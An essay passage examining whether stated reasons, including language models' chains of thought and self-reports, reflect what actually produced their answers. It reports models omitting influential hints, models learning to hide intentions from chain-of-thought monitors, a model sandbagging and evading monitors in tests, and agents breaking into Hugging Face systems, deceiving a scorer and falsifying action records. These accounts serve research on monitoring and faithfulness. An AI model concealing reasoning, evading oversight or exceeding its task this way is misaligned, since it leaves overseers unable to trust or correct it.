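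The test is harder to apply when a person could give another reason for the same act. Sandis imagines Frank, who hires Arno instead of Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank believes otherwise only because he is biased against women. Sandis says that typing speed was still Frank's reason, and that his bias explains why he was wrong about who types faster. To test this, we could show Frank the results of a typing test before he decides. If he then hires Maureen, his belief about typing mattered. If he hires Arno anyway, saying that Arno has a better telephone manner, we should start to suspect that typing speed never mattered.

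But we can't be sure from one appointment that Frank's stated reason wasn't his real one. The driver who raised his arm to greet a friend would have raised it to signal if she hadn't been there, but greeting her was still his reason. Similarly, Frank may have decided based on typing speed and considered telephone manner only once he knew the results. There would be stronger evidence if he made many appointments and the qualities he valued changed each time to suit the man. His stated reasons would then make no difference to who got the job, even if he sincerely believed each of them.

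It therefore helps to ask whether a person had her stated reason in mind before she finished choosing, and whether she would have chosen differently without it. If she thought of it only afterwards, it was not her reason, however well it fits her choice. If she had it in mind but would have made the same choice anyway, it might still have been her reason, and we have to find out whether something else would have taken its place. Thinking aloud can help answer the first question, but the second usually requires an experiment.

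Some of Nisbett and Wilson's cases don't involve an agent's reason. The students who named Tide had only been asked to name a detergent, and Tide came to mind. "My mother uses it" was a guess about why it came to mind, so Sandis's distinction can't make it true if the real cause was the word pair. Someone who jumps back before he knows that he has seen a snake is a similar case. He may say afterwards that he jumped because he saw one, but Sandis doubts that he jumped for a reason.

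A shopper whose reason passes the test may still be wrong about what influenced her. If the pair of stockings on the right seemed smoother because of its position, she can truthfully say that she chose it for its smoothness, but she was wrong to think it was smoother. If she also told the interviewer that position had made no difference, she was wrong about that too.

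## Whether a model's written reasoning is part of what it does

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text comes first, it could have helped to produce the answer, unlike an explanation requested afterwards.

### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. So once a model has written "36", it is part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards.

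Suppose someone asks how many pencils a shop has left if it had three boxes of twelve and sold ten. A model writes "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 − 10 = 26", and answers 26. The first line could be any of these:

- A working step. The model uses the written 36 to get to 26, much as a person doing long multiplication uses figures she has already put on the page.
- A report. The model multiplies three by twelve in its internal calculations and the line correctly records this, but it would have reached 26 without writing anything.
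- Neither. The model reaches 26 in some other way, perhaps because its training text contained the same problem, and it writes the line because worked solutions usually have one.

The line could also be both a step in the model's reasoning and a report of it. That would differ from thinking aloud as Ericsson and Simon described it, where putting thoughts into words shouldn't change them.

Whether the reasoning is part of what the model does also depends on what we take it to be doing. If a teacher wants to see the working, the whole text is the performance, including the reasoning. Most studies try to explain only the answer, often a single letter in a multiple-choice test. For an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, the action is usually a tool call. This is text that makes other software do something, such as run a program or send a file. The reasoning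 contributes to an answer or a tool call only if the model uses what it has written.

### The hint test

In a hint test, researchers add a clue to a question and see whether it changes the model's answer. When it does, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the clue.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gives the example of a model that has to add 15 and 27. A note next to the question, made to look like a system message, gives the answer as 40. The model writes "15 + 27 = 40" and answers 40. It would presumably have answered 42 without the note, so an explanation of its answer has to include the note, but its chain of thought never mentions it.

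Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that clues could sway a model's answers even when its reasoning never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) then put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and leaked information. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1's acknowledged 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it for brevity.

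Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint, and followed the hint in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the rate at which their reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints about the models' own earlier answers.

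Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning and gives the model something to write about, whereas a helpful one fits in unnoticed.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In a second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the same models' text for words connected with each hint, such as "professor" or "expert". When models followed the professor's opinion, such words were missing from both the reasoning and the answer in only 2.4% of cases. Yet in the first paper, an AI judge that read the reasoning found that it acknowledged the influence of this kind of hint in only 53.9% of cases.

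Young points out that the two methods aren't strictly comparable, but we should expect the gap if models often mention the professor without giving his opinion as a reason. A chain of thought may name him when it restates the question and then argue for his answer on other grounds. The word search also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint as following it, so some of these answers may be mistakes the model would have made anyway.

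The word search is better suited to comparing the chain of thought with the answer that a user sees. Hint-related words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, using such words in 93% of its chains and in none of its 819 answers. Someone who reads only the answers therefore misses much of what the reasoning contains.

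Mehta's own experiment, on 11 models in December 2025, produced a lower figure, with models mentioning the hint in 20.7% of trials. Among the models with several hundred trials each, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the overall figure counts every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. Reasoning that leaves out a hint the model never used may be entirely faithful, so the figure doesn't show how often models leave out something that influenced their answer.

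Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When Mehta instructed them to look for hints and report them, they did so every time, but in a separate trial they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none.

### The intervention test

Researchers can also edit the reasoning itself and check whether the answer changes. In the pencil problem, they might replace the first line with "7 × 12 = 84", delete everything after it, and have the model continue from there. If the model writes "84 − 10 = 74", the error has carried through to the answer. If it writes "36 − 10 = 26", the altered line did not affect the answer. It might also correct the error by writing that there were three boxes, not seven.

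Lanham and colleagues tried several such interventions on Claude models in 2023, including cutting chains short and adding mistakes to them. They found that the text affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others. Jia and Mu (2026) tried to explain this variation in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They tampered with chains that had led Google's small model Gemma-2-9B-IT to correct answers, and collected 21,238 continuations. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

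| Questions | Share the model normally gets right | Share of altered chains that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Altering the text led to more wrong answers on questions that were harder for the model. It nearly always reached the right answer on the easy maths problems, whatever the altered line contained.

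The comparison in the table is flawed because Jia and Mu used different kinds of tampering on different tasks. They changed numbers or operators in the school maths problems and inserted misleading sentences in the others. They therefore also tried misleading sentences on the school maths, which led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases, and changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, which did so in 64.5%. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of tampering. But misleading sentences had caused errors in at most about a quarter of cases on the harder arithmetic, so the kind of tampering seems to have mattered a good deal there.

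The pattern also appeared in a Llama model. In a DeepSeek model trained specially for reasoning, errors spread less often and the differences between tasks were smaller. All three models had between seven and nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading models have.

When the altered line didn't lead to a wrong answer, it was hard to tell whether the model had corrected the error or ignored it. An AI judge classified the model as silently ignoring the error in 4% to 89% of these cases, depending on the judge's instructions. The share of wrong answers didn't depend on those instructions.

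A wrong answer shows that the altered text influenced the model, but the original text may not have influenced it in the same way. Among the knowledge questions, errors spread in 53.7% of cases on "global facts", compared with 7.5% on high-school psychology. A question about a fact usually requires little reasoning. If a model is unsure of the fact and its written reasoning contains a confident false statement, it may simply accept the statement, much as it might accept a hint such as a professor's opinion.

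A correct answer also doesn't show that the original line had no effect. The model may use the 36 when it is there and redo the multiplication when the 36 is replaced by an 84 that doesn't fit the question. Like the driver who would have signalled if he hadn't been greeting his friend, the model may have a second method that it didn't use.

A cruder intervention removes the reasoning altogether. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, asked four models for only the final number on 100 school maths problems and compared it with the answer they gave after reasoning. The two answers differed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 27% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5.

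Mehta counts a chain as faithful when the model's answers with and without it differ, but that shows only that writing made a difference. A chain can accurately report something the model could also do without writing. The measurements are questionable too, since Claude's score rose from 27% to 89% when it produced five chains per problem instead of one. Producing more chains shouldn't change how much each one matters.

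### Two sentences that sound alike

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance without changing any of the text. They cut the chain off just before the step, have the model finish it 50 times, and record the share of completions that reach the same final answer. Then they include the step and repeat this. The step counts as important if including it sharply raises or lowers that share.

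While solving a competition geometry problem, one model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, it suggested checking the setup, which did not change its chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second time, it suggested checking the coordinates of a particular point. It found a wrong sign there, and that chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

Both sentences read like ordinary self-checking, and a reader would struggle to tell which one mattered. AI judges also struggled. The more capable ones identified important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best performance possible given the noise in the measurements. Listeners had similar trouble with people's explanations of choices those people had never made.

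On hard competition problems, nearly every chain contained at least one step that clearly changed the odds of a right answer. Such chains were less common on easier sets. But a chain can be necessary even if no single step changes the odds much. An accountant about to add up a long column will almost certainly get the right total, and each addition barely changes the odds, but she still has to do the adding.

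Du and colleagues also found that with "thinking" mode turned on, 61% of responses from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, up from 24% with it off. They say that the model had effectively solved those problems before the response began. But the continuations they counted included all the reasoning that came later, so the model may have been reliable and still have depended on that reasoning to reach the answer.

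### When the answer is already there

To find out whether a model has already settled on an answer, researchers have to stop it from writing any more or look inside it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did both with two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At points throughout each chain, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- They trained a small program, known as a probe, to predict it from the numbers inside the model.
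- They interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
- They gave the text so far to another AI model, which had to say whether the chain had committed itself to an answer and, if so, which one.

On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the first two methods could often predict the answer almost from the beginning, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

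Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe and the reader of the text improved, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its reasoning lagged somewhat behind what the probe could detect. The probe also predicted the MMLU answers of larger models earlier than those of smaller ones.

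The paper calls text "performative" if it still reads like deliberation after the model has become confident of its answer. On easy questions, stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy, which suggests that most of the later writing added little. On the science questions, it cut the text by 30%.

But a probe that predicts the final answer hasn't necessarily detected a decision. Someone who checks a strong hunch isn't pretending to reason, even if she almost always keeps her first answer. To tell a useful check from a pointless one, we would need to know what the model does when its initial answer is wrong. In the paper, passages where the model backtracks or reconsiders appeared almost entirely in responses where the probe also recorded large changes. This suggests that such passages often accompany real uncertainty, although the results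 were inconsistent about whether the passages and the changes occurred at the same moment.

In *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Šekrst (2026) draws on Dennett to argue more broadly that people's accounts of themselves are stories the brain produces without privileged access to its own workings, and that a chain of thought is a similar product. Šekrst compares it to a press release issued after the decision.

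The comparison to a press release fits the easy questions quite well. It also fits an experiment Šekrst cites, in which researchers at Anthropic traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it sometimes invented reasoning to support an answer it had been given. It doesn't fit the geometry problem, where finding the wrong sign made one answer much more likely. A press release can't change the decision it announces, but a model takes its own written reasoning as input, whether or not that text accurately records what went on inside it.

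### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose the right answer to a chemistry question is B, but the prompt says that a professor favours C. The model works through the options, writes that a bond is weaker than it is, and concludes that the answer is C. It never mentions the professor. When researchers correct the line about the bond, the model answers B.

The line passes the intervention test because the model used it to reach C, but the chain fails the hint test because the model would have described the bond correctly without the professor's opinion. Both results can be right, since the false line explains the answer and the professor's opinion explains the false line. In the same way, Professor Moody's mood explained why he found a reference in an essay pedestrian.

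The influence might also have bypassed the chemistry. If the model still answers C after researchers correct the line, the line probably played no part in producing the answer, like a shopper's praise for stockings she had already chosen because they were on the right. The original text could be identical in both cases, and the hint test would give the same result, so researchers would have to run both the hint test and the correction test on the same chain to tell the cases apart.

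A chain can also pass the hint test and fail the other one. A model might write "the professor says C, so I'll go with C". If researchers delete that sentence, the model may still answer C, because the professor's opinion is still in the question. The sentence would then be a correct report of the influence, but the answer would not have depended on it.

Jia and Mu say their test measures only how the text affects the answer, not whether the text reflects the model's internal calculations. A low score on one test is therefore compatible with a high score on the other. A chain of thought may accurately show part of how a model reached its answer but leave out the part that someone checking for bias most wants to know.

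### When the work has to be on the page

The case for trusting written reasoning is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without it. Most language models compute each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps they can carry out one after another. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and build on them. It can't easily succeed if it leaves those results out or replaces them with something unrelated.

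Du and colleagues cite two 2025 works for this view, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Both report that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The 2026 results for hard questions fit this, since altering steps did more damage there and the text kept pace with the probe more closely.

Young also describes METR as arguing that a chain of thought can be informative even if it is unfaithful. Researchers use "monitorability" for how well a reader of the reasoning can detect what a model is doing or planning. This differs from faithfulness because a chain that misdescribes how a model calculated a sum may still reveal a plan to cheat.

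But the argument from necessity applies only to what the model has to write to succeed. A model may need a great deal of text to work out a long plan to sabotage a program, but it needs none to favour the answer that a professor prefers. The professor's influence can therefore be missing from the chain even when the question is hard and the rest of the chain is essential. So we should expect written reasoning to be a better guide to complicated plans than to simple biases.

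Training can also change the reasoning that models write. Šekrst describes work by Baker and colleagues, who found that when training put too much pressure on the chain of thought, models learned to keep their intentions out of it and continued cheating. If trainers reward reasoning for looking acceptable, a model may write it because it looks acceptable, regardless of how the model produced its answer.

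When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra deliberately underperformed without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage that OpenAI had asked for.

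OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do when asked, but they don't measure how often it hides its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that in its other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions.

It found no sign that Astra was concealing reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it suggests that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The argument from necessity predicts the same thing. But the model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes monitorability as "significantly lower" for most lengths of output. So the decline wasn't confined to short responses, although a long response may not have needed much reasoning.

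Some OpenAI researchers had expected this kind of trouble. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several of them helped write a 2025 paper that described chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 700 agents took part. OpenAI let two staff members from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days on its premises studying the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers.

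METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. In both, agents discussed how to fool the scorer and hoped to learn more about it from records held at Hugging Face. They wrote much of this before acting, so they weren't answering an investigator's question about why they had acted.

The agents' actions and circumstances support the same conclusion. They had already found a way to produce data that counted as correct answers, so they had little need to steal any. Many were also confident that their own task had no legitimate solution. The attack grew out of earlier projects aimed at the scorer, and the agents became less interested in it when it yielded nothing useful for those projects, although many of their runs also ended around that time.

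This is much like checking whether a player really threw sidearm because he was short of time. If the agents had been trying to get answers, they should have stopped once they could produce them. They didn't stop, which would be evidence about their aim even if nobody had read their reasoning.

The agents' reasoning explains why they went to such lengths to understand the scorer. They believed that it would examine how they had obtained an answer and reject the answer if they had cheated. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have submitted their answers successfully. They acted on a mistaken belief, as Paul did when he left a theatre he thought was on fire. An investigator who knew only what they did and how the scorer really worked would have had trouble seeing why they did it.

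The agents tried many times to alter the record of their actions, but METR noticed that they didn't seem interested in manipulating their chains of thought. They wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. This makes it less likely that the reasoning was a cover story, but it may still have been incomplete. In the hint tests, models often left out an influence with no sign that they planned to hide it.

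METR also had to use AI agents to read most of the material, because there was far too much for three people. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR worries this made some of the behaviour look better than it was. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small-scale tests.

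Readers can check only part of the evidence, because OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought and METR had to paraphrase the rest. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A commenter on the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms.

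Even if METR is right about the purpose of the attack, individual agents may have had other reasons for joining it. Many arrived after the project had begun and received requests from other agents. METR says they joined because they thought the research would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher noted that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this inclination. However, METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

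Agents that joined the attack had recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. The forum version also describes an agent that called the activity malicious and decided to take no part. So recognising that the attack was wrong did not by itself determine whether an agent joined. Researchers could test which considerations in an agent's reasoning affected its decision by changing the passage that states one of them and running the agent again from there. METR couldn't try this with the model responsible for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.

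## What a model's account of itself explains

When a user asks a model how it reached an answer, the model's explanation, unlike a chain of thought, comes too late to have affected that answer. It is a report, like the fielder's remark to her teammate, and it can be wrong in the same way.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens.

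Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer. But the researchers had traced how the model adds, and they found two pathways that run side by side:

- One pathway deals with rough size. It treats the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and produces a total near 92.
- The other deals with last digits. It matches a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a total ending in 5, much as people remember single-digit sums.

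The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The second pathway produces only the last digit, so it has no 1 to carry. The 9 comes from the estimate of size.

To trace these pathways, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement for part of the model out of 30 million "features". They did this because most of a model's neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Features are active less often and tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. For a particular question, the researchers could then graph which features affected which others on the way to the answer. They removed the features that contributed little and grouped similar ones by hand to make the graph readable.

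The graph describes the replacement model, so it gives only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap a group of features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When they suppressed the features for the 6 at the end of 36, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for the 9 at the end of 59, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 should have given a number ending in 2.

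The answer 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 plus 9 also leaves a 1 to carry. The better evidence against carrying is that the features for "near 92" stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the last digits, whereas in the school method the tens depend on the sum of the ones. A more decisive test would be to swap in features for numbers ending in 1 and 2, which add up to 3 and leave nothing to carry. A model that carried should then answer 83, and a model with the two pathways should answer 93.

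The last-digit features are also active in other contexts. Those for "6 plus 9" become active when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of a journal in which each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so the year must end in 5. When the researchers replaced these features with those for "9 plus 9", the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what happens in the model. Their method also doesn't explain what determines which earlier words the model draws on, because it copies those patterns from the original model.

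Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they studied three mid-sized models and concluded that the models represent numbers along a helix and add by manipulating the helices of the two numbers. This may be another description of much the same process, or different models may add in different ways. The two-pathway account may well need revising, but the helix account doesn't make the model's own explanation any more plausible.

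### Where the statement comes from

The pathways explain why the model answered 95, and would do so even if nobody had asked a second question, but they don't explain why it then mentioned carrying.

To explain why a model's account of how it adds can differ from its actual method, Lindsey and colleagues look to how it learned each skill. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people say that they carry the one, but it learned to add as training adjusted its internal calculations. Training did not require the explanation to match the method.

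This is plausible, but they have much less evidence for it than for the pathways. Their graph traces how the model reaches the answer "95", not how it produces the sentence about carrying. To test their suggestion, one could train a model on text in which people explain the same sum by adding 60 and subtracting 1. If the model's explanation changed but its pathways stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the two have separate sources.

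A schoolteacher who had never used a language model could have predicted Claude's reply, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers predicted what readers would say. Claude might still have drawn on something like memory, because it can carry information forward from its earlier calculations, while a stranger would have only the transcript. But if it did draw on those calculations here, it described them wrongly.

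The model did combine the 6 and the 9, so "I added the ones" is loosely true, like Shakey's answer about drawing white lines. The part about carrying is wrong, more like the answer about mental clay.

### Reports that depend on what is inside

One wrong answer about addition doesn't show that models are always wrong about themselves, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reviews several studies with better results. In work that first appeared in 2024, Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This improves on Nisbett and Wilson's comparison because the observer, here the second model, has been trained on the subject's behaviour. If the second model still does worse, the first is probably using information that the records don't contain.

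Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices and found that the models could describe this tendency when asked. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to report on their own internal states. Results like these concern how a model tends to decide, not how it reached a particular decision, so a model could correctly call itself a risk-taker and still give a false account of why it took a given bet.

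Song and colleagues found that some smaller models had no special access to their own knowledge of language. They reserve "introspection" for access that an outsider doesn't have, while Comsa and Shanahan accept a weaker definition. The philosopher Robert Long had argued in 2023 that nothing about language models rules out introspection, and proposed training them to introspect.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. The description must also depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The model must not infer the description from its own output. Finally, it must have registered the state internally before describing it, a condition Lindsey says he has not tested directly. The reply about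 carrying is inaccurate, so it fails the first condition.

To test the others, Lindsey changed the model's internal state himself. To get a pattern for a concept such as dust, he recorded the model's internal activity as it prepared to talk about the word "dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed something before it had written the word, and then name the right concept.

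Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. In one of the odder failures, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean was calm.

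Macar, Li Yang and others report in a follow-up study that some openly available models can also detect injected concepts at modest rates. The ability was missing from models that had only learned to predict text, and appeared during the later training that turns them into assistants. Lindsey advised this study, so it isn't fully independent.

Lederman, a philosopher, and Mahowald, a linguist, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. The first two rows of the table give each model's results for the layer where it did best.

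| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False reports without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models detected injections much more often than they correctly identified the injected concept. Their wrong guesses were mostly common, pleasant, concrete words, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then make up the concept. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior.

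They think that even the right guesses may not come from recognising the concept. Injecting a concept's pattern makes a model more likely to write about that concept, and it may name the concept for that reason alone. Qwen named the right concept far less often when they stopped the injection before its reply began. In another experiment, they put the concept word in the model's earlier reply, where it would normally have written "Ok." This helped the model name the concept more than it helped it detect the injection, as we would expect if naming and detection have different causes.

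Lederman and Mahowald's other controls suggest that some of the detection isn't real either. In many layers, an injection made the models just as likely to say that a different model had received one. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. In 16.3%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still said "yes" more often to the question about its own state, so Lederman and Mahowald think some real detection remains.

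A model could be very good at detecting that something unusual had happened to it and still be unable to describe its ordinary methods, so this ability gives little reason to trust its account of how it added two numbers. The model would be a little like the fielder who correctly feels that she has to go back but is wrong about what her eyes are doing.

### Training the two to agree

If a model's account of itself doesn't match its behaviour, developers could train it until they agree. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose something like this. Developers usually score a model's answers one at a time. Pres and colleagues would also score sets of answers together, using a function φ that, in its simplest form, gives 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training would then aim for a high value of

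usual score + λ × average φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. One of the answers in the set can be the model's description of its own behaviour.

A consistency score doesn't determine whether the account or the behaviour has to change. Pres and colleagues distinguish the two directions, much as Anscombe did with the shopper and the detective. They call it "self-description" when training changes the account to fit the behaviour, and "self-alignment" when it changes the behaviour to fit the account.

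Which is better depends on the case. If a model describes itself as honest and misleads its users, we want it to behave differently. If it says that it carried the one, we would normally want it to stop saying so, since its method of adding works perfectly well. (Someone who needed to check its arithmetic might prefer a model that really did carry.)

The two kinds of training may be hard to separate in practice, because the same parameters produce both the account and the behaviour. Correcting what a model says about addition could also change how it adds. Pres and colleagues describe a procedure that treats either the account or the behaviour as fixed while adjusting the other, but it fixes only the training target. Developers would have to trace the model's pathways again after training to find out whether it still adds the same way.

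Addition also shows why φ has to test more than answers. Carrying gives the same sums as the two pathways, so if φ only compared the model's explanation with its answers, the false explanation would get a perfect score. Pres and colleagues discuss a stricter version, in which the explanation has to predict what happens when researchers alter the model's internal activity. In the test with digits that add up to 3, an explanation that mentioned carrying would predict 83, so it would get a lower score if the model answered 93.

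Even then, the model might only have learned to recite a new description. Lindsey points out that a model can correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it learned to say so in training, not by examining itself. A model could learn to say "I estimated the size and worked out the last digit" in the same way. To check, researchers could change how the model does a particular addition and see whether its description changes too.

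Training also cannot make the original statement true. If Claude learned to carry, it could truthfully say that it carried in later sums, but it would still not have carried when it first answered 95.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge other risks. A model might become consistent by giving answers too cautious to contradict one another. People who judge its explanations may prefer those that sound right, as "I carried the one" does to almost everyone. A model might even learn to be consistently deceptive. They reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report that it intended to deceive. That is a reasonable hope if training has taught the model to describe what it does, but there is much less reason to expect such a report if training has taught it to write what the judges like to read.

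### What each position would have an investigator do

Someone following Dennett would first record the model's report that it carried the one. She would then ask again in different words, without hinting at an answer. Next she would look for what produces the report, both in the model's training text and in whatever connects its calculations to its explanations. She could inspect and alter both. Dennett could do this with Shakey only in imagination, and nobody can do it with a fielder.

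An experimenter who applies Dennett's method to a language model has to assume that the model's words express beliefs. Dennett's notion of belief is undemanding, so this is fairly easy to grant, but his method also requires the speaker to be sincere. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and it is hard to say how she could remove that pressure, as she would try to do with a human subject. She could drop the assumption and explain the reply simply as text, but then she would no longer be cataloguing how things seem to the model.

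The history of this example is another reason not to begin with the model's statement. Lindsey and colleagues found the pathways by studying the calculation, and asked the model about its method only to see whether it could describe it. If they had started from its description, they might have looked for a step that carries the 1.

Šekrst draws on Dennett's view of the self to argue that if conscious experience partly consists of the brain's stories about itself, training a model to report its workings exactly would remove the gap between story and workings that proponents of such theories look for. Šekrst doesn't claim that models are conscious, or that unfaithful explanations are evidence that they are. The reply about carrying, for example, needs no inner life to explain it if the model was repeating what textbooks say.

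An investigator who followed Dreyfus would ignore the model's account of how it added and study how it did the addition. She would find that the model doesn't follow the rule for carrying when it adds, although it can state the rule and the rule appears throughout its training text. She doesn't need to suppose that the model has any beliefs. But only the negative half of Dreyfus's view, that skilled action isn't a matter of following rules, applies to the model. He and Kelly also thought that a skilled person feels drawn to act by her surroundings, and there is no evidence in the graphs that the model feels anything like this when it answers 95.

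McDowell's approach requires the most of the model. His investigator would ask the model why it answered 95, and it might say that the user wanted the sum. She would then check whether the request governed the calculation. There is some evidence that a model's wider task does govern its calculations. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the expression "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for "4 + 5" pushed it towards answering 9, but other features indicated that the calculation was unfinished, and Claude used the 9 to reach 27.

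A pocket calculator also gets this right, and nobody thinks it multiplies for a reason. To say that the request was the model's own reason, McDowell would need to show that the model understands what it is doing, as the fielder does when she stops because the umpire has called the play dead. He regards people as rational agents from the start, so he never has to argue that they understand what they are doing, but whether a model does is the main question in dispute.

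Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to Anscombe's concerns. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude then said that the word had been an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's internal activity before that point, Claude accepted the word as intended. So what Claude says about its intentions can depend on its earlier internal state, not just on the text. Claude hadn't written the word in either case, though, so its claim to have intended it was false. The claim was a record, like the detective's list, rather than practical knowledge, which helps to bring about what it is knowledge of. The state that led Claude to claim the word played no part in putting it there.

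An investigator can ask separately why the model gave the sum, how it found it, and why it later mentioned carrying. She could study the first question by changing the request and the second by altering the pathways inside the model. She could study the third by changing the wording of the follow-up question or the explanations in the training text. She doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the model has beliefs or reasons. If it does, they will appear in the answers to one or more of these questions.

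### Whether a model has beliefs or reasons

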